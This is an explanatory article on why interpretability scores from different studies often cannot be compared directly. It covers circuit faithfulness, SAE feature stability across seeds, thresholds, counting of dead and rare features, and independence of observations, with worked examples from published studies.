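# Comparing interpretability results across studies: design, estimands, thresholds and independent units

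## Interpretability scores and what a comparison between them assumes

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. A typical study picks a behaviour, such as completing a certain kind of sentence, and identifies the parts of the network that produce it. Many studies also score how closely the explanation matches the network and how much of it stays the same when someone repeats the analysis. Readers then compare the scores, and an explanation that scores 90% looks better than one that scores 70%.

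Comparing two interpretability scores works only if both measure the same thing in the same way, and often they don't. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that researchers use basic terms such as "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" for quantities that differ from paper to paper, which makes the results hard to compare.

### Heads, circuits and ablation

Most of this research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer passes text, split into words or pieces of words (tokens), through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token position to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. The heads and MLPs all read from and add to a running vector called the residual stream. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use as a test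 bed, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144 heads.

A component is any head, MLP or edge (a connection that carries one part's output to another) that a study evaluates. A circuit is a subgraph of these components that the researchers say produces a given behaviour.

The best-known circuit comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small performs indirect object identification (IOI). In their example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. They built their prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. A simple rule solves every prompt: list the names, remove the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues traced this rule to 26 attention heads. Some detect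 the repeated name, some steer attention away from it, and some copy the remaining name to the output.

To test whether these 26 heads are enough for the task, the researchers switched off the other heads and checked whether the model still answered correctly. Switching off a component, called ablation, means replacing its activation (the numbers it outputs on a given input) with another value. That value can be zero, the component's average activation over a set of reference prompts, or its activation on a different prompt. The choice determines what information is removed. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts with three unrelated names, which removes the names' identities and the fact that one of them repeats, but keeps the grammar that all prompts from a template share. Setting the activation to zero removes the grammar as well. Wang and colleagues did not ablate the MLPs, so their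 result is about heads only. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, later showed that the circuit's score changes considerably with such choices.

The score itself rests on the logit difference. The model gives every possible next token a raw score, its logit, and a token with a higher logit gets a higher probability. For the example sentence:

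logit difference = logit(Mary) − logit(John)

If Mary's logit is 15.0 and John's is 11.5, the difference is 3.5, and the model assigns Mary about 33 times the probability of John (e to the power 3.5). Over 100,000 prompts, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 for the whole model. Ablating the heads outside the circuit lowered the average to 3.10. Since 3.10 / 3.56 = 0.87, they reported that the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

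Studies differ even on how well GPT-2 small does the task. Wang and colleagues found that the model ranks the indirect object above the subject 99.3% of the time, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of roughly 80%. These figures need not conflict, because the model can rank the indirect object above the subject and still rank a third word first. In Wang and colleagues' data, the indirect object got only 49% of the probability on average. If accuracy requires the indirect object to be the most likely token, it can be far below 99.3% on the same outputs.

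### Sparse autoencoders and seeds

Attention heads are part of a model's architecture, but other studies use learned components, usually from a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE has an encoder, which turns a model's activation vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder, which reconstructs the original vector from that list. Training reduces the reconstruction error. Each entry in the list is a feature (or "latent" in some papers) and has its own direction in activation space. Researchers hope that a feature responds to something a person would recognise, such as percentage signs.

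A seed is a number that fixes a random process, so that the same seed gives the same result. Studies use seeds to fix different processes, so "stable across seeds" can mean three different things. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), the seed sets the random initial weights, and every SAE is trained on the same data in the same order. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), the seed also determines which data samples are used for training and evaluation. In *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026), which searches for IOI circuits in GPT-2 small under thousands of combinations of settings, the seed selects the prompts.

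To compare two SAEs, one has to decide which feature in the first corresponds to which in the second. The position on the list is no help, because the order is arbitrary. Researchers compare directions instead, with cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two vectors, divided by the product of their lengths. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the products sum to 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For u and w = (5, 0), it is 15/25 = 0.6. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared only if the similarity was at least 0.7 (they checked the encoder and decoder directions separately), so u would match v but not w. Under that rule, 42% of the features in their first pair of SAEs were shared.

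The usual measure of overlap between two circuits, whose components have fixed names, is the Jaccard index, which is the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two circuits of 10 edges each that share 6 edges have 14 distinct edges between them, so their Jaccard index J is 6/14, or about 0.43. Each circuit also contains 60% of the other's edges. "43% overlap" in one paper and "60% overlap" in another could therefore describe the same two circuits.

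### Estimand, estimator and estimate

Statisticians distinguish between the estimand (the exact quantity a study sets out to learn), the estimator (the procedure for approximating it from data) and the estimate (the resulting number). Training material from ICH, the body that harmonises technical rules for medicines, describes the estimand as what to estimate and the estimator as how to estimate it. It warns that without a precise estimand, people will misread the reported effect. *What Is Your Estimand?*, a methods article for quantitative researchers, adds that authors should state the estimand in terms that don't depend on any statistical model.

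For the IOI task, the average logit difference over every prompt the 15 templates can generate is an estimand. Drawing 100,000 prompts and taking the mean is an estimator, and 3.56 is the estimate.

More data can resolve a disagreement between scores only if it comes from sampling error. For scores between 0 and 1, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound under which 1,000 independent draws put the estimate within about 4.3 percentage points of the estimand at 95% confidence. With 100,000 draws, the margin shrinks to about 0.4 points. If two teams have different estimands, extra draws only make each team more certain of its own number.

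### Faithfulness and stability as averages

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model does. Asiaee writes scores of this kind in one general form:

θ = E[Y(X, I)], with X drawn from D and I drawn from Π

X is an input, such as a prompt, and D is the population of inputs. I is an intervention on the model's insides, such as an ablation, and Π is the population of interventions. Y is the score for one input under one intervention, and E takes the average. One common Y is normalised recovery. The researcher runs the model on a corrupted prompt, with the names changed so that the answer is no longer available, and restores the activations of chosen components from the clean run:

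recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt, −0.5 on the corrupted one and 2.7 after the patch, the patch recovers 3.2 of the 4.0 lost, or 80%. Asiaee cuts off recovery values below 0 and above 1 before averaging.

The score depends on D and Π as well as on the explanation. Asiaee compared a digit-recognising network with compressed copies of it, while swapping in hidden-unit values from other images. The best copy agreed with the original on 99% of trials when each unit had a 10% chance of a swap and on 69% when the chance was 50%, so either figure is incomplete without its swap rate.

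Stability is how far a result agrees with itself when some stated part of the study is repeated or changed. The standard formula comes from older work on choosing input variables for statistical models, and *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) gives it as an average over all pairs of K repeated results:

Φ = [2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ M(rᵢ, rⱼ), summed over all pairs i < j

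Here rᵢ is the result of repetition i, and M is any measure of similarity. Three repetitions make three pairs. If the pairs have Jaccard indices of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, stability is their mean, 0.4. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) applied this to circuits in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They resampled the prompts 100 times, ran the whole discovery procedure on each resample, and reported the mean pairwise Jaccard index.

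Stability can also be measured for a single component. For each SAE feature, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a similar feature reappears in an independently trained SAE. If a similar feature reappeared in 6 of 8 further SAEs, the estimate would be 0.75. Whether 0.75 counts as "stable" depends on a threshold, a cut-off that turns a continuous score into a yes or a no.

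High faithfulness does not imply high stability. Wang and colleagues describe a hypothetical model with two identical, separate circuits, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. Each circuit is faithful on its own, but if an analysis finds one in its first run and the other in its second, the Jaccard index between the two results is zero. A method can also be perfectly stable without being faithful, for example if it ignores the data and always selects the first ten heads.

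### Five questions to ask of any score

Suppose now that two teams publish papers on the same language model. Team A reports that 70% of its components are stable, and Team B reports 45%. Both worked with SAEs of 1,000 features. The obvious reading is that Team A has the better method. Before accepting it, a reader should ask:

1. What did each team vary between its analyses?
2. What quantity did it estimate?
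3. Where did the cut-off lie?
4. Which components did it count?
5. Which observations were independent?

Any one of these could account for the whole gap, with the other four held equal and neither method better than the other.

A stability score depends on what the study varied. If 300 of 1,000 features disappeared when the initial weights changed, and another 250 disappeared when the training data changed too, a team that changed only the weights would keep 700 features, while a team that changed both would keep 450. Méloux and colleagues draw a similar distinction in circuit discovery between variance from resampling the prompts and sensitivity to changing the method, and a paper can report either one as "stability".

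Two teams with identical data can correctly calculate different scores because they are measuring different quantities. Say each trained three SAEs, and that of the 1,000 features in the first, 700 have a match in the second, 700 have a match in the third, and 450 have a match in both. Team A averaged the two match rates and got 70%. Team B calculated the share of features with a match in both other SAEs and got 45%.

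Cut-offs affect scores more crudely. If 450 of 1,000 features have a closest counterpart with cosine similarity of at least 0.9, and another 250 have one between 0.7 and 0.9, a team using a cut-off of 0.9 reports 45%, while a team using 0.7 also counts the other 250 and reports 70%.

A score also depends on the component set, which is all the components a team includes in the denominator. Suppose 600 of 1,000 features fire often, and 420 of those are stable, while the other 400 fire rarely, and 30 of those are stable. Over the full set, stability is 450/1,000 = 45%. A team that drops the rare features before scoring gets 420/600 = 70%. This concern is realistic because Gerasimov and colleagues found that low-frequency triggers dominate among unstable features. The same issue arises with circuits. Wang and colleagues describe their 26 heads as 1.1% of the model, counting every combination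 of a head and a token position, but those heads are 18% of the model's 144 heads.

Independence is harder to see because it affects how much a score can support without changing the score. Suppose the teams did everything identically and each trained just one pair of SAEs. If the 1,000 features are treated as independent, the 25-point gap is nearly twelve standard errors wide, far beyond chance. But all the features in a pair are affected by the same random variation in its two training runs, so they form one dependence unit, a group of observations with a common source of variation. The independent unit, the level at which the study takes a new sample, is the pair of runs, and each team has only one. If stability varies from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 12 points, in a roughly normal distribution, two teams using the same method will get scores 25 or more points apart about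 one time in seven.

Averages over pairs have a version of this problem because any two pairs that share an analysis are dependent. Mahale compared all 28,580,580 pairs of 7,561 analyses and accounted for this dependence by resampling analyses, not pairs, to get error bars.

The same questions apply when two scores match. If Team B had also reported 70%, but with a threshold of 0.9 where Team A used 0.7, its features would be more stable than Team A's, and the matching percentages would not show the difference.

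## What is varied between runs in a stability study

Because seeds can control different random processes, "stable across seeds" is a claim only about what a study changed between runs. The main candidates are:

- the initial weights, which are the random numbers an SAE starts training from
- the data order, meaning the sequence in which the SAE sees its training data
- the prompt sample, through a new draw from the same templates
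- the prompt wording, where the task stays the same but the sentences change
- the underlying model, which the researcher trains again from scratch before repeating the analysis

The studies in this section all keep the underlying model fixed, so they measure how stable an analysis of one model is. Retraining the model would test whether a finding holds for that kind of model in general, but it would also make the results harder to compare. Feature directions from two SAEs trained on the same model can be compared by cosine similarity because they share coordinates, but separately trained models have no shared coordinates. Attention heads, whose stability the next section covers, are similarly hard to match across models, because the third head in one model may have the same function as the seventh in another.

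### The archetypal SAE

A dispute over archetypal SAEs shows how much stability results depend on what changes between runs. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) proposed these SAEs in *Archetypal SAE* as a remedy for unstable features in image models. They trained each SAE four times and report that they changed only the random seed. To compare two SAEs, they used the Hungarian algorithm to pair the features one to one so that the average cosine similarity was as high as possible, and they reported that average as the score. On DINOv2, an image model, the usual TopK SAE, which keeps the k largest feature activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, scored 0.542. Their relaxed archetypal SAE scored 0.927, and its reconstructions explained 89.3% of the variance in the activations, against 89.5% for the TopK SAE.

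In an ordinary SAE, the decoder's directions, together called the dictionary D, can point anywhere. An archetypal SAE builds them from the data:

D = WC

Each row of C is the centre, or centroid, of a cluster of activations found by the k-means algorithm. Fel and colleagues used 32,000 centroids. Each row of W holds non-negative weights that sum to 1, so every feature is a weighted average of centroids. If the centroids are (4, 0) and (0, 2) and a feature's weights are 0.25 and 0.75, its direction is (1, 1.5). Such an average lies inside the centroids' convex hull, the region they enclose. Training changes W but not C. The relaxed version adds a correction of length at most δ to each feature, so a feature can lie slightly outside the hull.

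Fel and colleagues argue that features in an ordinary SAE can drift away from the data in a different direction on each run, and that the hull prevents this. They also prove an upper limit on how far apart two archetypal dictionaries can be. When both runs use identical data, the limit is 2√k‖A‖, where k is the number of features and ‖A‖ is the overall size of the data matrix. Any two dictionaries inside the hull satisfy this limit, so the proof gives no reason to expect two runs to agree.

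### A shared start

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, have a simpler explanation for the high score, which is that the runs share a starting point. In Fel and colleagues' code, W starts as the identity matrix, which puts all of each feature's weight on the centroid with the same index and makes D equal to C. The correction starts at zero, so two runs with the same centroids have exactly the same dictionary before training. An ordinary TopK SAE starts each run with new random directions. The gap between 0.927 and 0.542 could therefore come from the constraint, the shared start or both.

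In the archetypal runs, the seed still changes the encoder's initial weights and the data order, but these affect the dictionary only through training. In Paulo and Belrose's runs, the seed changes all the initial weights but not the data order, yet both papers describe their results as stability across seeds.

Brzozowski and Chung distinguish "stability", where two runs agree at the end of training, from "stabilization", where runs that started apart move together. A shared start can produce stability without stabilization. To tell these apart, they switched the constraint and the shared start on and off separately. They tested DINOv2, using the rabbit images from Fel and colleagues' public example notebook, and layer 6 of Pythia-160m, a small language model. In the results below, distance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, so lower means more similar dictionaries.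 R² is the share of variance that the SAE reconstructs.

| Condition | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 R² | Pythia-160m distance | Pythia-160m R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal SAE, k-means start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal SAE with the constraint off, k-means start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| TopK SAE, k-means start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

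On DINOv2, giving an ordinary TopK SAE the k-means start cut the distance from 0.433 to 0.068. Adding the archetypal constraint with the same start raised it to 0.243. The pattern was the same on Pythia-160m, with smaller gaps. In both models, the shared start accounts for all of the archetypal SAE's advantage, and the constraint reduces it. The constraint also made reconstruction worse, especially in Pythia-160m.

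The last two conditions match to every digit because they are the same model. An archetypal SAE with its constraint off is a TopK SAE that starts from centroids. The two results therefore count as one and don't confirm each other.

### Distance over training

The table has no archetypal SAE with a random start, which would show whether the constraint itself makes separate runs more alike. Brzozowski and Chung tested this condition in another experiment on Pythia-160m, tracking the distance between two runs over 50 million tokens of training. In that experiment they used a quicker measure, the average distance from each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary.

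Two ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts moved steadily closer and ended about 0.17 apart. Two archetypal SAEs with random starts also converged, from about 0.88 apart to about 0.35, but these constrained SAEs finished about twice as far apart as the ordinary ones. The archetypal SAEs with a shared start stayed at zero distance throughout, so they can't be used to test convergence. The curve for ordinary SAEs fits an earlier result from Paulo and Belrose, who found that longer training increased the share of features that two seeds had in common.

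The flat line at zero doesn't mean that a shared start always survives training. The table gives a distance of 0.170 for archetypal SAEs with a shared start on the same language model, in a different training run and with the stricter one-to-one measure. Brzozowski and Chung also argue that the correction's limit, δ, keeps two runs within 2δ of each other. That would be true if W were fixed, but training also changes W, which can move a feature anywhere inside the hull.

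Someone who needs a similar list of features after every retraining can reasonably use a fixed start, but someone who treats a feature's reappearance as evidence that the model uses it needs runs that could have produced different features.

Brzozowski and Chung's experiments are much smaller than the original ones. They used one class of images and one layer of one language model, and tried only the example notebook's settings. Fel and colleagues trained on about 1.28 million images and tested several image models. The replication therefore can't show how much of the original gap between 0.542 and 0.927 came from the shared start, and the constraint may help at larger scale or with other settings. It also doesn't test Fel and colleagues' separate claim that archetypal SAEs are better at recovering known objects from composite images. As of October 2026, Fel and colleagues do not appear to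 have published a reply.

### Centring and cosine similarity

Brzozowski and Chung raise a second problem, with the measure itself. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors as seen from the origin, so if the data are clustered far from the origin, all the vectors point in roughly the same direction. For example, the points (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or 0.98. Subtracting their average, (10, 0), from each point, which is called centring, gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1.

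Real activations have an offset of this kind. The average similarity between two k-means centroids was 0.362 in Pythia-160m and 0.298 in DINOv2, and centring the data reduced it to 0.002 and −0.001. Two unrelated centroids therefore have a similarity of about 0.3 on uncentred data, which raises the similarity scores of any method that keeps its features close to the centroids.

Fel and colleagues write that they standardised their data, which includes centring, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or the accompanying code library. The notebook's stability scores therefore include the offset. The paper's scores may not, since other code may have produced them. The results in the table above exclude the offset because Brzozowski and Chung centred their data first.

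### One seed for all of Gemma Scope

A shared initialization can also affect comparisons between different layers of a model. Balagansky and colleagues (2024) matched features in one layer with features in the next using Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 language models. If the matches are real, researchers can follow a feature through the model.

DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose in personal communication that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the matches between layers probably depend on this shared seed. If two SAEs have the same size and initialisation procedure, the shared seed makes feature 500 in one layer start out pointing in the same direction as feature 500 in the next. If neither feature moves far during training, the two will still match at the end, regardless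 of what the model does.

Paulo and Belrose did not retrain the SAEs with separate seeds, so their report does not show how many of the matches would disappear. Some should remain, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and adjacent layers therefore carry much of the same information. But in Llama 3 8B, Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs trained on the same layer with different seeds, each with 131,000 features, had only 30% of them in common. A direct test would be to train the second layer's SAE from several new seeds and match it to the first layer's again. If the match rate stayed about the same, the shared seed would not explain it.

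### Four sources of variation in circuits

Circuit discovery usually involves no training, so runs differ in their prompts and in the researcher's choices rather than in initial weights or data order. Méloux and colleagues measured variation from four sources: differences between individual prompts, resampling of the dataset, rewording of the prompts and changes to the method's settings.

Measuring an edge's effect exactly requires replacing its activation with the one from a corrupted prompt and rerunning the model. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so doing this for every edge is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. It multiplies the change in each edge's activation by the gradient, the rate at which the output responds to that activation. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the gradient over several steps between the corrupted prompt and the clean one.

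Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small for individual prompts, on IOI and on Greater-Than, a task where the model must complete a date range with a later year. An edge's effect typically had a standard deviation of about half its mean, so an edge with an average effect of 0.10 would vary by about 0.05 from prompt to prompt. Because the effects are exact, this variation reflects real differences in how much the edge matters on each prompt, not measurement error. With EAP's estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, so the approximation adds noise of its own. Dividing the standard deviation by the mean exaggerates the variation for edges whose average effect is close to zero, though.

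They then looked at whole circuits, which they found with EAP-IG in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They changed the dataset in three ways. The first was a bootstrap, which resamples the prompts with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The second was to generate new datasets, and the third was to paraphrase the prompts. Their overall averages do not all cover the same cases, because they did not paraphrase the subject-verb agreement task, where the model must choose between singular and plural verbs. The right-hand column below recalculates the averages over the five model-task combinations that appear in all three conditions.

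| What changed | Mean Jaccard index, as reported | Mean Jaccard index, five shared combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.80 |

Resampling the same prompts changes the circuit more than generating new ones, which is odd because, in statistical theory, the averages of two bootstrap samples should differ by about as much as the averages of two new datasets of the same size. Méloux and colleagues take the result to mean that the mechanism is fairly robust to changes in the prompts, while individual edges are sensitive to sampling noise. Another possibility is that the conditions also differed in something else, such as the number of prompts. For Llama-3.2-1B on IOI, the circuit's answer differed from the full model's on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap condition and only 15% with new datasets, a gap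 that resampling alone is unlikely to cause.

Changing the method's settings had the largest effects. Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations of EAP and its variants on the same data in the instruction-tuned Llama model. On Greater-Than, six of the seven produced circuits with almost the same error, 19% or 20%. The Jaccard index between these six circuits and the median circuit, the most typical of the seven, ranged from 1.0 to 0.086. There is no reason to prefer one of the six over another based on error alone.

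Some of the low overlaps come from very small circuits. On IOI, one configuration found 9 edges and the median circuit had 6. Their Jaccard index was 0.071, or 1/14, so they shared one edge. With circuits this small, one more or one fewer shared edge changes the index a lot. A later section covers Mahale's larger grid, which combines seven choices on IOI.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap resamples. Of the eight combinations of model and task they tested this way, only GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement passes, and it gave the same circuit every time.

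### Causes of the variation

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, listed at ICML 2026) traces part of the effect of resampling to the way EAP-IG scores edges. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an edge's activation by the average gradient, so it gives every step between the two prompts equal weight, even steps where the activation barely changed.

Suppose edge A's activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in a first step, where its gradient is 1, and from 0.9 to 1.0 in a second step, where its gradient is 5. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1.0 by the average gradient of 3 and gives A a score of 3.0. But most of the change happened while the gradient was low, so multiplying each step's change by its own gradient gives only 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. Edge B's activation rises by 0.5 in each step with a constant gradient of 2, so B scores 2.0 either way. If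 the output is the sum of the two edges' contributions, B contributes more, yet EAP-IG ranks A first.

The step-by-step score is called conductance, and Wu and colleagues named their method CEAP after it. They prove that when the output is a sum of separate contributions, conductance always ranks edges correctly, while EAP-IG's score can misrank them. Real transformers combine contributions in more complicated ways, so the proof supports the method but doesn't guarantee that it finds the right circuit.

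To test CEAP, Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from a pool of about 10,000, found a circuit for each set and compared all six pairs. They did this with four models and three tasks. The circuits from CEAP overlapped as much as or more than those from EAP-IG, and were about equally faithful. These overlaps are not comparable with the bootstrap figures from Méloux and colleagues, because Wu and colleagues sampled without replacement and analysed each prompt template separately, which removes a source of variation.

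They also examined why a circuit that is faithful on average can score terribly on single prompts. Their measure, unfaithfulness, is

U = |1 − Q(circuit) / Q(model)|

where Q is how much the output changes between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. If Q is 0.5 for the model and 0.4 for the circuit, U is 0.2. If Q is 0.005 for the model and 0.105 for the circuit, the gap is still 0.1, but U is 20. Wu and colleagues found that the extreme scores came mostly from prompts where the model's own Q was close to zero. On those prompts, the unnormalised gap between circuit and model tended to be smaller than elsewhere. They conclude that this variation is largely harmless, and that it reflects the division more than a fault in the circuit.

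Wu and colleagues are less optimistic that circuits stay stable when the wording of prompts changes. When they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, the circuits grouped by template. For GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, while circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. An average over both groups is a mixture whose contents depend on how many prompts of each kind the researcher included. In one case, Wu and colleagues tried to encourage plural verbs on one prompt by patching a circuit found on another, and the model shifted towards singular verbs.

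They also tested models that other researchers had trained to use few connections, since sparsity might force a model to reuse one circuit for every template. In the sparser models, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks. This suggests that the models were reusing the same parts for everything rather than developing one circuit per task.

The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls it "impossible" to find a comprehensive circuit for a task. The abstract in the paper makes the milder claim that this "may be challenging", which fits the evidence better. The experiments cover a few simple tasks and mostly small models, and they don't rule out a core of edges that many templates share.

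Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, where differences between single prompts can cancel out. This may explain why Wu and colleagues' findings seem to contradict the 0.80 overlap that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing. Wu and colleagues' clearest example also comes from subject-verb agreement, the one task that Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase.

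## Which components are counted

Two studies that vary the same thing between runs can still report different percentages because they divide by different numbers of components. For SAEs, the largest differences come from whether studies count features that rarely or never fire, and for attention heads, from which layers they include.

### Dead features

Many SAEs contain dead features, which don't fire on any of the text a researcher tries. Suppose an SAE has 1,000 features, of which 200 are dead. If 400 of the 800 live features reappear in a second SAE and none of the dead ones do, the SAE shares 50% of its live features, or 40% of all its features. Both figures are correct, and a reader who knows what fraction of the features is alive can convert one into the other:

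share of all features = share of live features × fraction alive

The formula assumes that dead features never match, which is reasonable when the two SAEs start from different random weights. The reconstruction error doesn't update a feature that never fires, so the feature stays close to its random starting direction. If the SAEs start from the same weights, their dead features can match perfectly, and including them raises the score.

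The measured effect of a training change can depend heavily on whether dead features are counted. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model, with and without an L2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the SAE's weights to the training loss. The penalty raised the share of live features that reappeared across seeds from under 2% to about 35%. But at k = 40, it also reduced the number of live features from 16,384, the full dictionary, to 1,699. With the penalty, then, about 595 features reappeared (35% of 1,699), or about 3.6% of the full dictionary. The improvement is more than tenfold among live features but could be less than twofold among all features.

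The denominator can also change which method scores higher. In a smaller experiment on images of handwritten digits, Jedryszek and Crook compared the L2 penalty with an L1 penalty, which uses the absolute size of the weights. Under their usual training settings, L1 had the higher percentage of shared features among all features (14.1%, against 12.5% for L2), but L2 had the higher percentage among live ones (22.5%, against 14.1% for L1). Unusually, they count a feature as live if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1, whether or not it fires.

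A similar problem affects their steering test, in which they added a feature's direction to the model's activations and an AI judge checked whether the text moved towards the feature's described meaning. The success rate was 13.0% with the L2 penalty and 6.3% without it. But they tested only features for which an automated system had produced a valid description. With the penalty, 185 of the 300 sampled features had one, compared with all 300 without it. If the 115 features without a valid description count as failures, the success rate with the penalty falls to 8.0%, and the remaining gap could be due to chance.

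A study of live features can reasonably use only those as the denominator, but anyone who wants the SAE to cover everything in the model needs to know how many features died. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting the percentage of dead features and the rate of duplicates alongside stability across seeds.

### Frequent and rare features

Live features differ in how often they fire, and the mix of frequent and rare ones can change a score as much as dead features do. Suppose two methods have these results:

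| | Frequent features shared | Rare features shared | Frequent features in the SAE | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 80% | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Method Y | 75% | 25% | 80% | 65% |

X is better by 5 points in both groups but worse by 25 points overall. X's overall score is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 30% = 40%, while Y's is 0.8 × 75% + 0.2 × 25% = 65%. Y scores higher because most of its features are in the group that both methods reproduce well. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

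The remedy is to give both methods the same mix, which statisticians call standardisation:

standardised score = Σ w(g) × s(g), summed over all groups g

Here s(g) is the share of features in group g that reappear, and w(g) is the weight given to that group for both methods. X scores 5 points higher than Y under all three weightings: 55% to 50% with weights of one half each, 40% to 35% with X's own mix of groups, and 70% to 65% with Y's.

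The choice of weights matters more when each method does better on a different group of features. If Y reproduced 40% of rare features instead of 25%, Y would score higher with equal weights (57.5% to 55%) and X would score higher with Y's mix (70% to 68%). Neither method would then be better in general, so a report should give the results for the two groups separately.

Standardisation also requires both papers to report results for the same groups, which they seldom do. The standardised score measures something different from the raw score. Whatever its value, only 40% of features picked at random from X's dictionary will reappear.

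Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) published a breakdown of this kind in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-160M with different seeds, matched the features one to one, and grouped them by how often they fire:

| Firings per million tokens | Features | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
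| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.514 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.742 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.837 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.888 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.964 |

The mean, weighted by the number of features in each group, is 0.83. If 80% of the features were in the 2.4 to 54 group and 20% in the 54 to 1,200 group, it would be 0.76, even though no group would be less stable.

Song and colleagues attribute the pattern to how an SAE divides up a limited dictionary. In artificial data with concepts of known frequency, the number of features an SAE devoted to a group of concepts grew with the group's frequency to the power of about 1.4, so a group that appeared twice as often got about 2.6 times as many features. Rare groups got too few features to cover all their concepts, so SAEs trained with different seeds can cover different subsets of those concepts.

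### The features Paulo and Belrose counted

Paulo and Belrose counted every feature in the dictionary. They classed a feature as shared if it passed the 0.7 cut-off (examined in a later section) and the Hungarian algorithm gave it the same counterpart when matching encoder directions as when matching decoder directions. They called the remaining features orphans.

Paulo and Belrose trained their main SAEs on 8 billion tokens to reconstruct the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M. Each SAE had 32,768 features. After finding the 42% overlap between the first two seeds, they trained seven more SAEs and compared all 36 pairs. About 35% of the features in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight, so about 65% reappeared at least once. A study could therefore report these SAEs as "42% stable" or "65% stable", depending on whether a feature has to reappear in one particular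 SAE or in any of the other eight.

The share of features found in only one SAE fell more and more slowly as the number of seeds grew. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the data better than one that falls to zero, which suggests, by extrapolation from only nine SAEs, that some features would remain unique to one SAE however many were trained.

Many of the orphans have a clear meaning and are not just noise. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on an automated test, well above the average of 0.72 for all features. On average, though, features that reappeared in more SAEs had better descriptions.

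Paulo and Belrose also tested what makes the overlap larger or smaller:

- **Dictionary size:** larger dictionaries had less overlap. This fits the 30% overlap in Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs had four times as many features.
- **Active features:** overlap fell as k increased.
- **Layer:** overlap was nearly constant across the middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last one.
- **Position in the layer:** in GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small language model, SAEs on MLP outputs overlapped more than SAEs on the residual stream. In Pythia they did not.
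- **Architecture:** in GPT-2, SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on their activations overlapped more than TopK SAEs.

Llama's low figure can't be attributed to dictionary size alone, because the model is different too. But an experiment by Song and colleagues suggests why size could matter. They generated data from 80 known directions and trained SAEs with 160 features. The SAEs recovered the true directions well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but agreement between two seeds was only 0.77. With twice as many features as directions, several features could represent the same direction, and each seed produced a different selection.

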